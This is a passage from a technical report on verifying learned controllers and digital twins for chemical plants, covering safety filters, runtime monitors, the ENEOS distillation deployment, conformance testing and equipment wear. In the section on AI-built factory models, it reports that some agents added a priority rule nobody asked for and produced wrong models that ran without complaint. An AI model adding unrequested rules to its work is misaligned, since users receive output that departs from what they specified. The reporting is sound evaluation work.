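Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, explain why reinforcement learning is attractive for chemical plants. MPC has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which is difficult when the model is strongly nonlinear or includes on-off choices. A learned policy is optimised during training, so choosing an action takes little computation. For batch processes, building the model that MPC needs is also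 slow and expensive.

The drawback is that a learned controller needs a lot of practice. Practising on a real reactor could overheat it, so most training takes place in a simulator. The company therefore still needs a model of the process, although the program only has to run the model, not optimise over it in real time.

### Why training does not enforce limits

Reinforcement learning maximises the average total reward, and a good average can include rare disasters. Suppose that running the reactor harder adds £1,000 to the reward for each batch, but pushes the temperature past 90 °C in one batch in 200, which incurs a £100,000 penalty. The penalty averages £500 per batch, less than the £1,000 gain, so the program learns to run harder.

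A penalty of £1 million would remove the incentive only if the problem occurs during training. If a fault occurs on average once in 10,000 batches and training covers 5,000, there is about a 61 per cent chance that it never appears in training.

Researchers can also give the program an explicit limit on expected violations:

E[*c*₀ + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + …] ≤ *d*,

where *c* measures the violation at each step and *d* is the budget. If *c* counts minutes above 90 °C and *d* is 0.01 minutes per batch, a policy that spends ten minutes above 90 °C in one batch in every 1,000 stays within budget. Bloor and colleagues call constraints of this kind "typically insufficient for most engineering systems".

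Training can also fail in more ordinary ways. Brandner and Lucia trained 288 policies to control a simulated polymerisation reactor directly, and tested each on 50 batches. Only 58 policies finished every batch, and only two of those broke the limits in fewer than 5 per cent of the observed states. The better of the two still broke them in 1.54 per cent.

### A main controller, a monitor and a backup

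The usual remedy is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out complicated new controllers on safety-critical systems. Aerospace engineers have since used the idea in flight control. It has three parts, which in the reactor might be:

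- **Main controller:** the learned policy, which tries to finish batches quickly and has no guarantee of safety.
- **Backup controller:** a short program that closes the feed and opens the coolant fully.
- **Runtime monitor:** a program that decides, at every step, which of the two controls the plant.

The monitor has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Temperature alone isn't enough to determine this, because a batch at 80 °C may contain too much unreacted reagent for the backup to succeed, so the monitor also has to check that the reactor's state is within its limit.

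*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting the learned controller's authority instead of verifying the controller. As with the PLC trip, the proof still holds when the company retrains or replaces the learned controller, as long as that controller can't bypass the monitor.

Performance suffers when the monitor is too cautious. If engineers have proved that the backup works from 85 °C but have no proof for 88 °C, the monitor has to switch to the backup at 85 °C, even if the backup would have worked from 88 °C. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) identifies this as the main restriction on Simplex designs. Safety filters, which adjust a command instead of switching controllers, can make commands jump rapidly back and forth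 (chatter), which is bad for valves.

### One step of a safety filter

A safety filter receives the learned controller's proposed action and looks for the closest action that is provably safe. If the proposal is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.

The simple temperature model from the section on MPC illustrates one step. The batch temperature changes by a correction *u* of at most 5 K plus a disturbance of at most 2 K. It must stay within 10 K of its 80 °C target.

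Suppose the batch is 7 K above target and the learned controller proposes raising it by another 2 K, perhaps to speed up the reaction. The batch would then be between 7 and 11 K above target at the next step, so the worst case breaks the limit. The filter needs

7 + *u* + 2 ≤ 10,

which means that *u* can be at most 1. It therefore cuts the proposed rise from 2 K to 1 K, and the batch ends up between 6 and 10 K above target.

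The filter also has to check that the backup can recover from 10 K. The backup's full 5 K of cooling, combined with a disturbance of up to 2 K in either direction, brings the batch to between 3 and 7 K, well within the limit. Once the batch is within the limit, the backup can keep it there indefinitely, because a correction of 2 K is enough to offset the worst disturbance.

This proof is correct for the simple model, but that model leaves out the unreacted reagent. The reactor's heat and reagent equations show that if a quarter of the charge is unreacted at 90 °C, the batch keeps heating after the backup has closed the feed and opened the coolant fully. Even with no further disturbance, it reaches about 94 °C before it starts to cool. That is still far from decomposition, but it exceeds the 90 °C limit.

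With that much reagent in the tank, the backup can keep the temperature within the limit only if it takes over at about 88 °C or below. The filter would have to cap the worst case at 8 K above target instead of 10 K, so it would replace the proposed 2 K of heating with 1 K of cooling. A filter built on the simple model would have approved a temperature rise that the backup could not safely reverse.

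### Finding the safe states

The filter requires the set of states that the backup can recover from. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to determine this set.

One method is to calculate the whole set of recoverable states in advance, usually on a grid. This leaves little of the plant's safe range unused, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

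Another is to use a barrier function as a rule for each step. For the reactor, let *B* be the margin between 160 °C and the temperature the batch would reach with no cooling. The filter might allow *B* to shrink by at most a tenth each minute:

next *B* ≥ 0.9 × present *B*.

Under this rule, a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. If the cooling failed unnoticed during the feed, fresh reagent would reduce the margin by about 0.83 K per minute. The filter would allow this while the margin was 20 K, and would start to cut the feed once the margin fell to about 8 K. Checking the rule takes very little computation, but somebody first has to find a suitable function and show that the plant can always satisfy the rule.

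The third method, the predictive safety filter, works like MPC with a terminal set, except that it searches for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the learned controller proposed. It doesn't need a map of all the safe states, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. A variant called model predictive shielding avoids the optimisation by simulating one fixed backup, such as closing the feed, and rejecting the proposed action if the simulated batch breaks a limit.

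A filter can also operate during training, as Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. The filtered controller kept the cart within its permitted range and learned the task in fewer attempts than an unfiltered one. This makes it more plausible to let a plant's controller keep learning after installation, though the filter would then have to handle a controller that tries unusual actions by design.

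### Filters that are themselves learned

All three methods need a model of the plant. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that does not need one. In an ordinary predictive filter for a linear plant, engineers derive the constraints of a quadratic program from the plant's equations. Yin and colleagues kept the quadratic program but used reinforcement learning to set the numbers in its constraints.

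Keeping this structure makes the learned filter easier to verify than a general neural network. The certificate comes from searching all safe states and proposed actions for the worst case, where the filtered action brings the plant closest to leaving the safe set, or furthest outside it. If the plant stays inside even in that case, it can never leave. An exact search is hard, so a standard relaxation bounds the worst case instead.

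The certificate assumes that the plant is linear, that it has no disturbances, and that the filter solves its quadratic program completely. It also uses the plant's equations, so a company that didn't know them could train the filter but not verify it.

In simulations of the pole and cart with strong noise, an unfiltered controller broke the limits in 85 per cent of steps, and one with an ordinary neural-network filter broke them in about 10 per cent. The conventional predictive filter failed to find a solution. The learned filter had no violations, but the certificate did not cover this simulation because it was nonlinear.

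The test closest to process control used four connected water tanks. The conventional filter also had no violations in that test, and at the higher noise levels it changed the controller's commands less than the learned filter. The learned filter needed about 120 times less computation, but a reactor that changes over minutes leaves plenty of time for the slower calculation. The conventional filter with a good model looks like the better choice for the invented reactor.

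### The ENEOS Materials distillation column

The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant runs a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. The automation company Yokogawa supplied the controller, which uses a reinforcement learning method that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

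Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Changes in the weather upset the column, and the plant's existing controllers had not been able to take over the job. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored, describes how the companies introduced the new controller:

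1. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy on it.
2. Engineers examined the policy's behaviour, and went back to training if they couldn't explain it or if the energy saving was unclear.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The policy then controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off.

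In the first long test, the policy ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that all the product met its specification and that operators essentially only had to watch. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it cut steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. That percentage is of the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not of the whole plant's consumption. According to an ENEOS manager, by 2026 the policy had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

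These results measure performance, and they come from the companies that sell and use the controller. They are still fairly convincing, since a plant has little reason to keep a controller for four years if the product is bad. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model had stayed in use after modifications during a shutdown, but its customer case study, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes a new version that started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

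There is much less evidence about safety. If failures occur at a constant rate, 840 hours without one is still compatible with a failure every 12 days, at 95 per cent confidence. Four years without a failure would rule out a rate worse than about one every 16 months. HSE lets a company claim, at best, one dangerous failure in about eleven years for an ordinary control system, and supporting that claim from operating experience alone would take some 34 years without a failure.

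None of the accounts describes a proof or reports how often the rule-based limits or interlocks intervened. The operators told Yokogawa that they had no worries because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could return to normal control. Even so, during the 35-day test several operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

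Yokogawa and JSR did have a framework for assessing the controller. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA, 2021) lists their operation-optimisation project among seven practical examples of AI reliability assessment for plants. FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* explains that the guidelines connect such assessments to the HAZOP. However, according to Yokogawa's case study, the head of its project and a JSR manager had both served on the committee that wrote the guidelines, so the scrutiny was not fully independent.

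Yokogawa (2025) has since announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers together run a unit that removes acid gas. According to initial figures, the plant's use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas, fell by 10 to 15 per cent, and its use of electricity fell by about 5 per cent. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the company announced these figures. Here too, the companies trained the controllers on a simulator and relied on the plant's existing safety functions.

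### Statistical certification

A company could also test a learned controller in many simulated conditions and estimate how likely it is to fail. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this as a procedure that approves the controller, rejects it or abstains. If the procedure abstains, the plant keeps its conventional controller.

The company first writes a "deployment contract", a probability distribution over the conditions the controller should face, such as sensor noise, delays and drift. In the experiments, 70 per cent of the conditions were normal and 30 per cent were stressful. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of conditions drawn from the contract.

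The procedure searches for the conditions in which the controller starts to fail, and a neural network uses the results to predict its risk. A safety margin is then added to this prediction, based on 500 other controllers whose failure rates are already known. The margin is large enough to cover the network's underestimates for at least 90 per cent of them. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the procedure would treat three controllers as follows:

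| Predicted risk | Risk plus margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | Approve |
| 4% | 6% | Abstain |
| 7% | 9% | Reject |

This method, called conformal risk control, guarantees that the probability that a controller is both unsafe and approved is at most 10 per cent. Jang and colleagues tested it on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 21 types of disturbance. On average, 4.4 per cent of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best competing method. The procedure reached a definite decision in 88.6 per cent of cases.

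The guarantee requires that the new controller be a random draw from the same population as the 500, that the test conditions be separate from those used in the search and in training, and that the risk-predicting network not change afterwards. The first requirement is the hardest to satisfy in industry. Jang and colleagues produced their 500 controllers by varying the settings and random seeds of their training runs. A company would probably train many controllers and submit its favourite, which Jang and colleagues list as a violation.

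The contract also has to match the real plant. When 30 per cent of the conditions differed from the contract, the share of unsafe approvals rose from 4.4 to 19.4 per cent. If the procedure kept recalibrating, the share rose to 9.2 per cent. All of these figures come from simulators. Jang and colleagues advise companies to check the simulator and run the controller in the background before giving it control.

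DEPLOY-RL's 4.4 per cent is the share of approved controllers that turn out to be unsafe in simulation. It is not comparable to SIL 1, because a SIL limits how often a complete protective function fails when the plant needs it. A controller that counts as safe may also still fail in one condition in 20. If each daily batch in the invented reactor were one condition drawn from the contract, that would allow about 18 failures a year.

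The procedure also defines "failure" loosely, as a score below 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that combines limit violations, the worst outcomes and recovery time. A violation rate of 10 per cent lowers the score by only 0.05, so a controller can break limits regularly without failing. The procedure could help a company decide which controller to test behind a safety filter, but it can't replace the filter.

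### Learning the recipe instead of the moves

Brandner and Lucia tried a more modest use of reinforcement learning on their polymerisation reactor. The policy sets the numbers in an ordinary operating recipe instead of commanding the valves. The recipe has three phases and 14 numbers, including how quickly to increase the feed, what temperature to hold, when to start the next phase and how strongly the basic control loops react.

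Policies trained this way broke no limits on 50 test batches and finished them, on average, more than an hour sooner than a hand-tuned recipe. The best policy that controlled the valves directly was slower than the hand-tuned recipe. All the tests were simulations, and 50 batches are too few to rule out violations in as many as 6 per cent of batches.

Operators can read such a recipe before the batch starts its next phase, which they can't do with a stream of valve commands from a neural network. The recipe should also be easier to verify. For the invented reactor, engineers could set permitted ranges for the feed rate and temperature target, and use reachability analysis to check every combination in advance. A neural network would still choose the numbers, but only from values the engineers had already proved safe.

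## Can a digital twin serve as the world model?

A digital twin can provide the equations for a world model, but a verifier also needs a bound on how far the plant can depart from them. The predictive controllers and safety filters for the invented reactor relied on an assumed disturbance limit of 2 K per step, which nobody had derived. Converting a twin into a world model mostly means finding and justifying such bounds.

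### Simulators, shadows and twins

People use "digital twin" for several things, which Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, distinguish by how data moves. In a *digital model*, somebody enters the data by hand. Examples include a simulation of the reactor before anyone builds it and PLCWorld's simulated plants. In a *digital shadow*, data flows automatically from the plant to the model, so the reactor's sensors might correct the estimate of unreacted reagent every minute. A full *digital twin* also sends data back to the plant automatically, such as a new feed rate.

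The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a report by a committee of US scientific advisers, also makes two-way interaction central to the definition, but allows a person to relay decisions to the plant. Working examples of two-way interaction are rarer than publicity about digital twins suggests. Chen and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 10 per cent of studies demonstrated feedback from the virtual model to the physical system.

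A verifier could work with a design simulator, a digital shadow or a two-way twin. A design simulator is the easiest to verify because its equations stay fixed, though they may match the design more closely than the actual equipment. A digital shadow should fit the equipment better, but each correction from plant data changes the model that the proof was about. A two-way twin also sends commands to the equipment, so an error in its model can move a valve.

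### What a factory twin contains

Factory twins combine several kinds of model. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) describes SimuLean, an open-source simulator that contains three of them. A geometric model gives the 3D layout of machines and aisles. A discrete-event simulation jumps straight from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing. A physics engine moves vehicles through the layout, where they can collide or block each other.

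The choice among these can change the answer. In one test, two driverless vehicles served three machines along narrow aisles. A part spent an average of 787 seconds in the cell with fixed travel times, but 983 seconds, about 25 per cent longer, with physically simulated movement, because the vehicles held each other up. A simple travel model fitted to the recorded movements gave 986 seconds and ran far faster than the physical simulation.

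Many twins also have learned components, such as a neural network that imitates a slow simulation. Chen and colleagues observe that engineers commonly judge these networks by their accuracy on stored data rather than by how much they improve the decisions that depend on them.

To support the temperature proof, the reactor's twin would need the recipe steps and the heat and reagent balances. It would not need a drawing of the pipework, though one might help the maintenance crew.

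### One likely outcome or every possible outcome

The fitted travel model reproduced the average almost exactly, but the five physical runs behind that average ranged from 638 to 1,248 seconds. Someone deciding how many vehicles to buy may need only the average. But a proof that the average time in the cell never exceeds 1,000 seconds would succeed if it used only the single figure of 986 seconds, and its conclusion would be false for at least one of the five runs.

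Twins tend to predict one likely outcome because engineers usually fit them to keep the typical error small. If the reactor's twin predicts 99 temperatures exactly and misses the hundredth by 5 K, its root-mean-square error, a standard measure of fit, is only 0.5 K.

A verifier needs a model whose predictions include everything the plant can do. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) calls this property *reachset conformance*. At every time step, the outputs the model can reach must include all those the real system can reach from the same starting state with the same inputs. If none of the model's reachable outputs is unsafe, the real system is safe too.

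### Turning one prediction into a set

The conversion that Lützow and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. **Keep the existing equations** as the central prediction.
2. **Add disturbances** wherever the equations may be wrong. In the reactor these might be the reaction rate, the jacket's heat transfer and the thermometer reading.
3. **Find the smallest bounds** on the disturbances for which every measurement from a series of tests lies inside the predicted set.

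With suitably shaped sets, the third step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

Suppose the reactor's engineers allow a disturbance of up to 0.5 K per step, and errors simply add up. The predicted range then widens by 0.5 K in each direction at every step. One test batch might give these results:

| Step | Twin's prediction | Predicted range | Measured | Inside? |
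|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 °C | 79.5–80.5 °C | 80.4 °C | Yes |
| 2 | 81.0 °C | 80.0–82.0 °C | 81.7 °C | Yes |
| 3 | 82.0 °C | 80.5–83.5 °C | 83.8 °C | No |
| 4 | 82.5 °C | 80.5–84.5 °C | 84.1 °C | Yes |

The third measurement is 0.3 K outside the range, so the model fails. The engineers should first find out why, since the cause might be a bad thermometer or a real effect that the equations omit. If they find no fault in the measurement, they have to widen the bound. The error after three steps is 1.8 K, so a bound of 0.6 K per step is just enough to contain it, and all four measurements then pass.

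A bound of 0.6 K is still too small for a safety filter. Between steps 2 and 3 the error grew by 1.1 K, from 0.7 to 1.8 K. The filter takes a fresh measurement at each step and relies on the next disturbance staying within the bound, so the bound must be at least 1.1 K.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes three tests. Reachset conformance compares each time step separately. Trace conformance is stricter and requires that the model can reproduce the whole sequence of outputs, which the reactor's model can't do with a bound of 0.6 K. Simulation conformance also requires that it can reproduce the internal states, such as the unreacted reagent, so engineers have to measure those as well. Reachset conformance is enough for a claim such as "the batch never reaches 180 °C", but a claim about the order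 of events, such as "the feed stays closed until the batch has cooled", generally needs trace conformance.

### Why passing the test never proves containment

Engineers can run only a finite number of tests, and the next batch may behave in a way no test has shown. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification (2024)* states that conformance can be checked for the available samples but not proven in general. The same limit applies to the conformance test in *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems (2021)*, which compares a physical machine's measured outputs with predicted sets.

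Statistics can say something about the next batch. If engineers set *p* bounds using *n* tests, then under some technical conditions the expected probability that a new test stays inside the predicted set is at least

1 − *p*/(*n* + 1).

With one bound and 99 test batches, the chance that a new batch stays in the set is 99 per cent. A reactor that runs one batch a day could leave the set three or four times a year. The safety proof doesn't cover those batches, though they won't necessarily cause an accident. Raising the figure to 99.99 per cent would take 9,999 test batches, or about 27 years of daily production.

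The formula also assumes that the new batch is exchangeable with the test batches, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of conditions. A batch during a pump failure is not exchangeable with 99 normal ones, and a company cannot deliberately overheat a full reactor to collect the missing data. A twin fitted to T2 Laboratories' small-scale batches could have passed every test without including the second reaction, because none of those batches was hot enough to start it.

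Lützow and colleagues tried their method on a test bench for car brakes. They recorded eight braking runs, some with wet or corroded surfaces, used six of them to set six bounds, and kept two back. The predicted sets contained every measurement from both unseen runs, which is encouraging. But with six bounds and six runs, the formula guarantees only a 14 per cent chance that the sets will contain every measurement from a new run. A 95 per cent guarantee would need 119 runs. All eight runs also used the same brake disc and pressure command. The researchers acknowledge that useful guarantees would require many more runs, with varied commands.

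For a chemical plant, it is probably better to use measurements where they are plentiful and physics elsewhere. Data from ordinary batches can bound the thermometer error. The estimate of the heat that a full charge can release should come from laboratory calorimetry and a search for unwanted reactions, because no amount of normal production data contains it.

### Validation while the plant is running

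Engineers divide the work of checking a model into verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ). Mertens and Denil (2025) explain in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* that verification in this sense checks whether the computer solves the model's equations accurately. It does not prove safety. Validation compares the model with reality, and uncertainty quantification estimates how much known sources of error affect its predictions.

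The National Academies concluded that verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) for a digital twin has to be continual, because the plant, the sensors, the model and the decisions that depend on it all change. The committee also found that methods for assessing accuracy are mature for some models of a single component but less mature for learned models and for systems of many connected parts, and a factory twin usually involves both.

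Continual validation is harder than a laboratory test because the plant has to keep producing. Mertens and Denil assume that engineers can't run special experiments and must use data from normal operation, which limits validation to the conditions in which the plant normally runs. An earlier study they describe validated the twin of a car-parts line by comparing the number of parts produced, with a threshold for updating the model. Such a check can support production planning, but it can't establish safety, because a line can make the same number of parts whether or not a robot arm ever crosses an occupied walkway.

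Standards offer little help so far. The ISO 23247 series, published from 2021, sets out a framework for manufacturing twins, but according to *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid (2026)* it does not address VVUQ. A company can therefore follow the framework and check its twin only very lightly. *Towards AI-based Sustainable and XR-based human-centric manufacturing (2025)* describes a two-way twin built on the standard. The twin's general validation was a demonstration that the equipment, the simulation and a virtual-reality display moved together.

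NIST's *Digital Twins for Advanced Manufacturing*, a project page updated in July 2026, calls the lack of standards, including those for validation, a major barrier. Frechette, Shao and Pease (2026), in *Digital Twins Workshops Summary Report*, list verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) among the persistent challenges that experts raised at three NIST workshops. On 29 June 2026, ISO (2026) opened a ballot on a new project to add a VVUQ part to the series. The part would cover methods, metrics and case studies from development to decommissioning. Until that part is published, a company that wants to use a twin in a safety argument has to choose its own tests and defend them.

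### Vendor models and joined models

A plant rarely gets its whole digital twin from one source. The company that sells the reactor's chiller, for example, may supply a simulation but keep the equations secret, though engineers can still measure what goes in and what comes out.

Lützow and colleagues tested this with the brake's hydraulic unit, which they treated as a black box. They trained a small neural network to predict its pressure and then bounded the network's errors. The predicted sets were wider than those from physical equations, so predictions were less precise without access to the design. The team used the same eight runs for training and for setting the bounds, which left no unseen run to test the result. Since every run had the same pressure command, the data don't show how the unit would respond to a different one.

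The next problem is joining the submodels. Lützow and colleagues proved that if each submodel's set contains the behaviour of its own component, the joined model contains the behaviour of the whole system. This holds for components in series, in parallel and in feedback loops, provided the feedback depends only on earlier outputs. For a system of five components with three versions each, engineers could then analyse 15 submodels instead of 243 complete systems. The joined set is usually wider than one fitted to the whole system, because it allows for every component being at its worst at the same moment.

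The theorem requires each submodel to be right for the inputs it receives after the submodels are joined. Suppose the chiller's vendor tested it with one reactor and found that the coolant always stayed within 1 K of 40 °C. Two reactors feeding at once need more cooling than the chiller can supply, so the coolant warms beyond the vendor's bound. Both submodels passed their own tests, but neither was tested with two reactors feeding at once.

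A new part of the ISO series specifies three ways of composing twins from different suppliers (ISO, 2026). Manufacturers therefore have a standard for connecting twins but not yet one for validating them. At a minimum, every submodel should come with the range of inputs over which it was tested, and the combined system should raise an alarm when an input leaves that range.

### When an update invalidates the proof

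A digital twin is useful because it changes with the plant, but a proof applies only to the model that the verifier checked. If software adjusts the model overnight, the company's proof may cover only the previous version.

In one example from the brake tests, the researchers doubled one of the controller's settings and recorded a ninth run. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the pressure rose too fast to stay within the old model's predicted set. Any proof based on that set would no longer have covered the brake. They then updated the bounds, raising one from 1.30 to 1.71 and another from 0.27 to 0.73. The new set necessarily contained the ninth run, because they had used that run to calculate it, so a tenth run would have been a better test.

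If engineers have no data from the changed system, Lützow and colleagues suggest widening the bounds using engineering judgement and repeating the reachability analysis. They say this gives no statistical guarantee until new measurements arrive.

Not every update requires a new proof. If the equations stay the same and the new bounds lie inside the old ones, the old proof already covers every case. A company can exploit this by proving safety for a range of values from the start. Suppose the reactor's proof holds for any heat transfer between 9 and 11 kW per kelvin:

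| Twin's new estimate | What follows at the planned feed rate |
|---|---|
| 9.4 kW per kelvin | The existing proof still applies |
| 8.9 kW per kelvin | The verifier must run again; it may succeed, since the jacket can remove 356 kW at 80 °C |
| 8.6 kW per kelvin | The verifier should reject the plan, since the jacket can remove only 344 kW of the 350 kW released |

In the second and third cases, the plant should switch to its backup until a new proof is ready. The old proof can't justify continued feeding if the jacket is wearing out or the estimate is wrong.

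Automatic updates can also hide a hazard. The reactor's monitor uses a shortfall in the heat removed to detect accumulating reagent. A twin that adjusts itself to fit the data might instead lower its estimate of the heat of reaction. The shortfall would then disappear while the tank filled with unreacted reagent. Mertens and Denil first detect a deviation as an anomaly and only then re-estimate the model's parameters. For a reactor, a person should examine the anomaly before the software updates the model, and some parameters, such as the heat of reaction, should not change automatically.

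### Plant models built by AI

AI agents can now build some factory models in minutes. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira gave agents 18 written tasks, ranging from a single machine to published production lines, and let them work in SimuLean without human help. A separate program ran each model and compared it with the researchers' reference model. Throughput and machine use had to agree within 5 per cent, and queue contents and waiting times within 15 per cent.

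Claude Opus 5.5 built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts, typically in about two minutes and for about a dollar. In 2025, a panel of simulation experts expected that it would be another one to two decades before AI could build a model and run the experiments needed to answer a question. Earlier systems gave the AI less freedom. One in the researchers' survey, by Schmitt and colleagues, adapts a hand-written model in fixed steps and requires two human checks. In another, by Korth and colleagues, four agents set the parameters of a model in a commercial package.

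Across the main experiments, including a second Claude model and variations in the tools, the agents made 243 attempts. Of these, 207 were valid and six ran out of budget. The other 30 models built and ran without any complaint but gave wrong answers:

| Error | Models | Flagged by checks on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Counted an operator as working during a break | 15 | 15 |
| Doubled a demand figure that was already doubled | 9 | 0 |
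| Used the wrong time unit | 3 | 1, by accident |
| Added a priority rule nobody had asked for | 2 | 0 |
| Misread how a forklift handles loads | 1 | 0 |

SimuLean has an automatic gate that builds each model and runs it briefly to see whether it stalls. The gate examined 216 of the attempts and rejected none. When the researchers planted 45 defects in correct models, it caught four, all missing connections that halted a line. The behavioural checks in the table test, for example, whether parts are conserved and whether anyone is working at a stopped machine. They did better on the agents' errors, but the researchers wrote them after seeing how the agents failed, and they raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models. Comparison with a reference model caught 32 of the 45 planted defects.

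Models built by experts can also contain errors that go unnoticed. In a larger trial, agents rebuilt a published model of a welding workshop with overhead cranes and 13 operators. Three versions written as ordinary Python code agreed with one another but were about 6 per cent slower than the original, so the researchers examined the original stage by stage and found that it tied up the wrong crane during one assembly step. After they corrected the model and the written specification, nine new agent-built versions came within 0.4 per cent of the corrected model. One of the researchers had helped create the original model and prepared the specification, so the trial started from unusually good information.

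A second model built by AI is therefore a cheap and useful check. But agreement between AI-built models is weaker evidence than it looks. All nine attempts at the task with the doubled demand contained the same mistake, even though they came from two different Claude models. The researchers would have found nothing wrong if they had compared those nine only with each other.

"Valid" in these trials also means that a model's averages agree with another model's. That may be enough for production planning, but a safety proof requires comparing the model's extremes with the plant's. A model can match average throughput within 5 per cent and still omit the rare sequence of events that causes an accident.

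A wrong time unit in the reactor's model would be especially dangerous. If an agent entered the reaction rate at 80 °C as 1 per minute instead of 1 per hour, the model would still build and run, but it would show only about 0.4 per cent of the charge as unreacted during the feed, instead of 25 per cent. A verifier could then easily prove from the model that a cooling failure is harmless. An engineer could catch the mistake by measuring how much reagent a sample from the tank contains.

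## What happens to the guarantee when equipment wears out or fails?

When equipment wears out or fails, a proof remains valid but may no longer apply to the plant because one of its assumptions has become false. A company can test its equipment on a schedule, monitor the assumptions while the plant runs, and stop production when an assumption fails. These measures help, but they depend on sensors and people that can fail.

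### What each kind of wear does to a proof

| Degradation | Assumption it breaks | Effect on the invented reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Fouled heat exchanger | The jacket removes a known amount of heat per kelvin | Cooling can fall below the heat the reaction releases |
| Sticking valve | The valve moves when the PLC commands it to | Reagent keeps flowing after the trip program commands the valve to close |
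| Drifting sensor | Readings stay within a stated error | The controller holds the wrong temperature |
| Ageing catalyst | The reaction runs at a known speed | Unreacted reagent builds up |
| Bypassed interlock | The proved trip can act | Nothing stops the feed automatically |

Fouling is hard to notice because the controller compensates for it. A clean jacket can remove 400 kW at 80 °C, so the coolant valve needs to be only 87.5 per cent open to remove the 350 kW that the reaction releases. As deposits build up, the controller opens the valve further to keep the batch at 80 °C. Once the jacket has lost 12.5 per cent of its heat transfer, the valve is fully open, and after any further loss the jacket can't remove all the heat. Until then, the fouling shows in the valve position but not in the temperature record.

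A 20 per cent loss leaves 320 kW of cooling, 30 kW less than needed. According to the reactor's equations, the batch warms slowly at first and reaches the 90 °C trip in a little under an hour. Once the trip closes the feed, the reagent left in the reactor could heat the batch to about 130 °C at most, even with no cooling. This fault alone would therefore interrupt production without causing a decomposition.

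A drifting thermometer could be worse. If it read 15 K too high, the controller would hold the batch at 65 °C while the display showed 80 °C. The reaction would run at about a third of its normal speed, and more than half the charge would still be unreacted when the feed ended. A cooling failure could then take the batch to about 172 °C, above the 160 °C state limit. The controller would calculate that temperature as about 129 °C, and neither temperature trip would act.

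An ageing catalyst has a similar effect, even if the thermometer is perfectly accurate. If the reaction relied on a catalyst and the catalyst had lost half its activity, about 43 per cent of the charge would still be unreacted at the end of the feed. Without cooling, the reaction of that material would be enough to heat the batch from 80 °C to about 166 °C.

People can also disable a safeguard, by accident or on purpose. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety instrumented system of a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Chemistry World reports that the plant shut down safely.

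### The arithmetic of random failure

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that uses SILs, treats many hardware failures as random events with a known average rate. Hidden failures are the most troublesome. For example, a feed shut-off valve that has seized open looks like a working one until someone tests it or it fails to close when needed.

Suppose such failures occur at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test the device every τ hours. Just after a test, the probability of a hidden failure is close to zero. It then rises in nearly a straight line to λτ just before the next test, so the average is half of that:

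average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive this formula by assuming that the failure rate is constant, that hidden failures matter more than other causes of downtime, and that each test leaves the device as good as new. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the international standard's fuller formulas, which also account for repair time.

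If a device has a failure rate of 2 in a million per hour, yearly testing gives an average probability of 0.0088 that it has failed, which is in the SIL 2 range. Testing every three years raises the average to 0.026, in the SIL 1 range. Even with yearly tests, the probability reaches about 0.0175 just before each test.

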